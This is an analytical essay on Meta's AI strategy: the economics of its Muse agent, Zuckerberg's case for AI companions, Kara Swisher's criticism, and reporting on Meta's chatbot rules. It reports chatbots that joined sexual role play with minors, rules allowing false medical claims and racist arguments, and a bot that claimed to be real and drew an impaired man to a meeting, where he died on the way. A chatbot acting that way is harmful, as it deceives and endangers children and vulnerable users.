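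By a rough calculation, Meta's Muse agent would need many times its present number of users to cover much of the company's capital spending. Meta took in $64.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had 3.64 billion daily users, or about $18 per user. If every Muse account brought in ten times that amount, ten million accounts would produce about $1.8 billion a quarter. That assumption is generous even for North Americans, who are worth more to advertisers than most users. Meta's capital spending in that quarter was $34.9 billion. Muse need not cover all of it, because the data centers will last for years and do other work as well.

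"Our investments are paying off," Zuckerberg said when he announced the quarter's results. Revenue rose 26%, the same growth rate as a year earlier. Net income more than tripled, but large charges in both years distort that comparison. Veiga notes that a one-time tax charge of nearly $16 billion reduced the 2025 figure, while a $9.89 billion charge for a legal settlement reduced the 2026 one. Without those charges, Meta earned about $19 billion in each quarter, so profit barely grew despite the higher revenue.

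Gerut reported that Meta's free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, went from $10.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $2.1 billion a year later. Capital spending rose by $15.5 billion over the same period, which more than accounts for the $12.7 billion fall.

Meta can afford this spending for some time, as it could afford the metaverse. In October 2026, sixteen months after the Scale deal, Wang's laboratory released Muse Wonder, which Zuckerberg called Meta's "first frontier model", meaning one that ranks among the most capable. The release counts somewhat against Swisher's prediction about his prospects in AI, but she doubted the business as well as the technology, and Meta has not published Muse's revenue or costs. Meta's profits also do not yet reflect most of its 2026 spending, because accountants deduct the price of a data center from profits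 over the years the company expects to use it.

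## Chatbots, children and Meta's social media record

Zuckerberg promoted chatbots as company in *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on April 29, 2025. When Patel asked how to keep people's relationships with AI healthy, Zuckerberg said that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants "meaningfully more", perhaps 15. He thought AI would probably not replace in-person friendships, which he said were better in many ways, but he said people often cannot get as much company as they want. He expected the stigma around AI companions to fade. He also described lifelike avatars that people could keep on a permanent video call.

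Zuckerberg mostly trusted users to judge what was good for them. "People are smart," he said, and when a user values a habit that a designer thinks is bad, usually "they're right and you're wrong". Patel largely agreed, but doubted that people on TikTok were happy with how long they spent there. Meta's staff had also shown him a demo of its experimental glasses in which short videos scrolled past at the edge of his vision over breakfast. Zuckerberg replied that the demo was only meant to show multitasking, and that glasses should "get out of the way". He did not respond to the TikTok example, which is harder for him to answer because people can keep choosing something they wish they used less.

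### Swisher on AI friends

Swisher and Galloway discussed the remarks a week later in Pivot's *Trump's Movie Tariffs, Buffett's Retirement, and Elon's New City* (2025). The transcript does not label the speakers, but the context usually identifies them. Swisher said Zuckerberg sounded as if he had come to save people by giving them bots. Instead of three friends, she said, they would probably have "no friends and 15 bot friends, which is pathetic". She thought he "really believes this bullshit more than ever".

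Swisher also repeated a complaint from a woman working on AI ethics, whom she had met the night before, that it had not occurred to Zuckerberg to fix loneliness "in a way that included people". That is not quite fair to him, because he had also told Patel about glasses that would let a distant friend join two others in a room as a hologram. Swisher was also predicting that AI would replace human friends, which Zuckerberg had said was unlikely, though neither of them offered evidence.

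Galloway was harsher, calling Zuckerberg "an awful man" who wanted to "further sequester us from one another". He proposed keeping AI friends away from people under 18 and denying AI bots the protection of Section 230, the American law that generally shields websites from liability for what their users post. Swisher agreed that Congress should act.

A few days earlier, Axios' *Meta wants its bots to be your friends* had raised the more practical concern that a chatbot which knows the details of someone's life may serve Meta rather than that person, because Meta's business depends on people spending more time with its products.

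In an interview at the Reframe Festival in San Francisco, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Swisher said technology companies did not want to take responsibility for anything, "whether it's hurting children, which they do". She cited a young man who killed himself after developing a relationship with a bot, and whose mother she had interviewed. That bot belonged to Character.AI, not Meta. She also cited a Wall Street Journal report about Zuckerberg "pushing through bots that will be sexualized in some way", with children getting access to them. "They don't care," she said. "They just put it out there."

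In 2018 Swisher had told Frontline that Facebook's leaders did care but were careless. Her statement at the festival that "they don't care" is a much harsher judgment, even though it was about the industry as a whole. She described it as one of the messages of *Burn Book*. When the conversation turned to Meta's latest results, she also called Zuckerberg "fantastic" and "sort of an A-class manager."

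Fortune (2025) summarized the Journal's findings that Meta AI and user-created chatbots would join in sexual conversations, and sometimes escalate them, even when the user was underage or the bot was playing a minor. Bots with celebrity voices did the same. Zuckerberg had reportedly pushed to loosen the safeguards to make the bots more engaging, including by allowing explicit content in romantic role play. Swisher's summary blurs the important distinction between wanting looser rules for role play and wanting children to have access to it. Meta did not deny what the bots had done but called the Journal's test "manufactured", a defence weakened by the fact that children also try to get chatbots to misbehave.

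Swisher also worries about chatbots beyond Meta's. In a Clinton Foundation podcast, she and Chelsea Clinton discussed chatbots' tendency to flatter users and why Swisher had changed her mind about children and young teenagers having phones. At the festival she had already supported taking phones out of schools.

### The rules Reuters disclosed

In August 2025 Reuters published better evidence about Meta than either of Swisher's examples. *Exclusive-Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) described an internal document on how Meta's chatbots could behave. The document allowed them to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", give false medical information and help users argue that Black people are "dumber than white people". The reporter, Jeff Horwitz, found that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had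 approved the rules.

Horwitz told Hendrix (2025), in *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots*, that Meta's staff and contractors consulted the document when they trained the AI. They used it to decide whether a reply was acceptable, even if it was not ideal. One reply that Meta listed as acceptable praised the body of a user who had said they were eight years old.

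Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It removed the passages on romance with children only after Reuters asked about them, and said they were a mistake that its senior policy staff had never meant to authorize. That explanation is more believable for one badly worded line than for a worked example with written reasons why the reply was acceptable. The approvals show that Meta's internal checks failed to stop that example, though they do not prove that every approver read the page.

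Horwitz also reported the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a retired chef from New Jersey who had suffered a stroke and was showing signs of dementia. A Meta chatbot flirted with him, claimed to be real and gave him a New York address where they could meet. He set out to visit in March 2025, fell on the way and died of his injuries. Horwitz acknowledged that bad luck played a part and that Meta's chatbots carry a disclaimer. But the case is a serious problem for Zuckerberg's principle that users know what is good for them, because Wongbandue believed he was going to meet a woman, and his decision to go doesn't show whether he valued talking to a chatbot.

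A bipartisan group of senators, including Brian Schatz, Josh Hawley and Katie Britt, wrote to Zuckerberg on August 19. "The wellbeing of children should not be sacrificed in the race for AI development," they wrote, according to the Office of Senator Brian Schatz's *Senators press Meta on AI chatbots*. They pressed Meta to stop targeting advertisements at minors, to refer children in distress to mental health services and to spend more on research into how chatbots affect children. The letter's footnotes cite Zuckerberg's interview with Patel and a paper on the risks of using language models to personalize advertising (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2025).

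Senator Edward Markey had written to Zuckerberg about Meta's chatbots as early as September 2023. In a new letter published by his office, he concluded that Meta "fundamentally has no regard for child safety". He also cited a Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of teenagers said they had used an AI companion.

Meta then began training its chatbots to avoid romance and self-harm in conversations with teenagers. It also limited teenagers to characters designed for education and creativity, excluding personas such as "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl". According to The Decoder (2025), Meta spokeswoman Stephanie Otway admitted that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate and called the new measures interim. In September the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots from Meta and several other companies. Meta announced parental controls for its AI characters in October,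 and in January 2026 it said it would pause teenagers' access to the characters.

### The New Mexico filings and the 2026 verdicts

That same month New Mexico, which had sued Meta over children's safety, included internal company discussions in a court filing. In them, employees said Zuckerberg himself had rejected parental controls for teenagers' chats with the bots. Meta objected that this showed only what other people had said about him.

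Daring Fireball's *Meta’s Response to Reuters Report on ‘Romance AI Chatbots’ for Teenagers* (2026) includes a comment that people inside a company will lie about the chief executive's wishes to get what they want. Its author, John Gruber, called this "a good and fair point", but added that Meta had still released the chatbots to teenagers and that responsibility presumably rested ultimately with Zuckerberg. The Journal's report that he wanted looser safeguards is consistent with the employees' claims, but it is also second-hand, and the two accounts may not be independent.

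In 2026, Meta lost a landmark case about harm from social media, and New Mexico won an order against it. Alex Kantrowitz, who hosts the Big Technology Podcast, said the landmark decision supported a "novel legal theory" that a social network can be blamed for injuring its users. Both cases were about social networks, so they do not decide whether a company is liable for what its chatbot writes.

The sources consulted contain no comment by Swisher on the Reuters disclosure, the New Mexico filings or the 2026 verdicts.

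### The argument from past conduct

Swisher's remarks over the years contain most of an argument for distrusting Meta's AI, although she has not set it out in one place. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. **Zuckerberg controls Meta, and nobody can remove him.** Swisher has said this to him directly.
2. **Meta earns its money from advertising, so it gains when people spend more time with its products.** Swisher has called Facebook "always an ad company". The application to chatbots comes from Axios.
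3. **Meta overrules internal warnings about harm.** This is a reconstruction, based mainly on the New Mexico filings. The nearest thing in Swisher's own account is the meeting about Facebook Live, where she gave the warning herself and the staff called her negative.
4. **The law does little to punish the harm.** Swisher says this often. At the festival she recalled a television debate in which another guest claimed there were hundreds of rules on the technology industry, and she answered "zero".
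5. **Meta's chatbots will therefore probably harm people in the ways its social networks did.** Swisher's version is her advice not to "get fooled a second time", which she aimed at the whole industry. The inference from the four premises to Meta's chatbots is also a reconstruction.

Because Zuckerberg controls Meta, he can ignore critics, but he can also give up users or revenue for safety without asking shareholders. Meta did this when it paused teenagers' use of AI characters, although only after months of public pressure.

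The advertising incentive is real but probably explains less than it seems to. Character.AI faced lawsuits over the deaths of young users even though it had no advertising business comparable to Meta's. Competition for users may be enough to make a company careless. Horwitz thought companies were hurrying to find a use for AI that would pay for their investment, and he said it was still unclear how digital companions would make much money. Meta does have greater reach than its smaller competitors, because it puts its bots in the inboxes of people who already use its apps, whereas people must seek out Character.AI and open an account.

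The Reuters document does not fit the premise about internal warnings very well. It contains no sign that anyone at Meta objected to the passages on children and was overruled. The lawyers, policy staff and chief ethicist, whose job was to object, approved the rules. This is arguably more worrying than ignored warnings, because a company that ignores its staff can start listening to them, but that does not help if nobody gives a warning.

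Chatbots differ most from social media in legal liability. When Swisher pressed Zuckerberg about Infowars in 2018, they were arguing about something other people had posted, but a chatbot's replies come from Meta's own system. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, distinguished in Reuters between letting a user post troubling material and producing it. Horwitz told Hendrix more bluntly that a company cannot claim to be just a platform when its own chatbot wrote the words. Courts have not settled the question. If they agree with Horwitz, Meta will have a stronger financial reason to make its chatbots safe than it had with Facebook, and its record on Facebook will be a poorer guide to how it handles chatbots.

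Meta also corrected itself faster this time. It took more than two years after the 2018 interview to ban Holocaust denial, but it deleted the passages on children within weeks of Reuters' questions and announced the pause for teenagers about five months later. But the Reuters document was much harder to defend than a rule about false posts, so Meta may have moved faster more because the scandal was bigger than because the company had changed.

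The record supports distrust of the chatbots that Meta runs itself, even if some of the premises are weak. Meta's past conduct is evidence of its incentives and habits, but it does not prove anything about a new product. By 2025, however, Meta's chatbots had a record of their own. The most damaging evidence, the rules on children, comes from that record and not from a comparison with Facebook.

The argument is weaker for models that people download. Someone who runs Llama on their own computer does not see Meta's advertisements or depend on its rules for chatbots, and Meta gains nothing from the time they spend with it. Outsiders can also test the model. But Horwitz said Meta used its rules in training, and any behavior a model learned that way would stay in its weights until somebody trained it out. Another company could build a flirtatious companion from the same model, and then parents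 would need to consider that company's conduct as well as Meta's.

### Zuckerberg's case for trusting Meta's agent

Zuckerberg told Patel that people can tell whether a product improves their lives and that Meta should be slow to overrule them. His defence of Meta's newer products starts from that view. He also says Meta's glasses will let you "interact with your agent" while "present in the moment", which would answer the complaint that phones pull people away from each other.

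Fortune (2026) called this a hard sell for an advertising company. The service could reportedly gather "continuous audio" and take photographs "every few seconds", and Fortune recalled the Cambridge Analytica affair. An agent needs a great deal of private information to be fully useful, so its users would have to trust Meta with more than they ever put on Facebook. Sherry Turkle, who studies how people relate to technology, raised an objection that doesn't depend on privacy. She told Fortune that Zuckerberg's vision would "delegate things that other people savor".

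The better argument for the Muse agent is its planned business model, a subscription for heavy users and later a transaction fee. A subscriber who pays to get errands done has no reason to want a longer conversation, and Meta would have less reason to encourage one. The transaction fee would create a different conflict of interest, because Meta would earn more when the agent bought something than when it advised the user not to.
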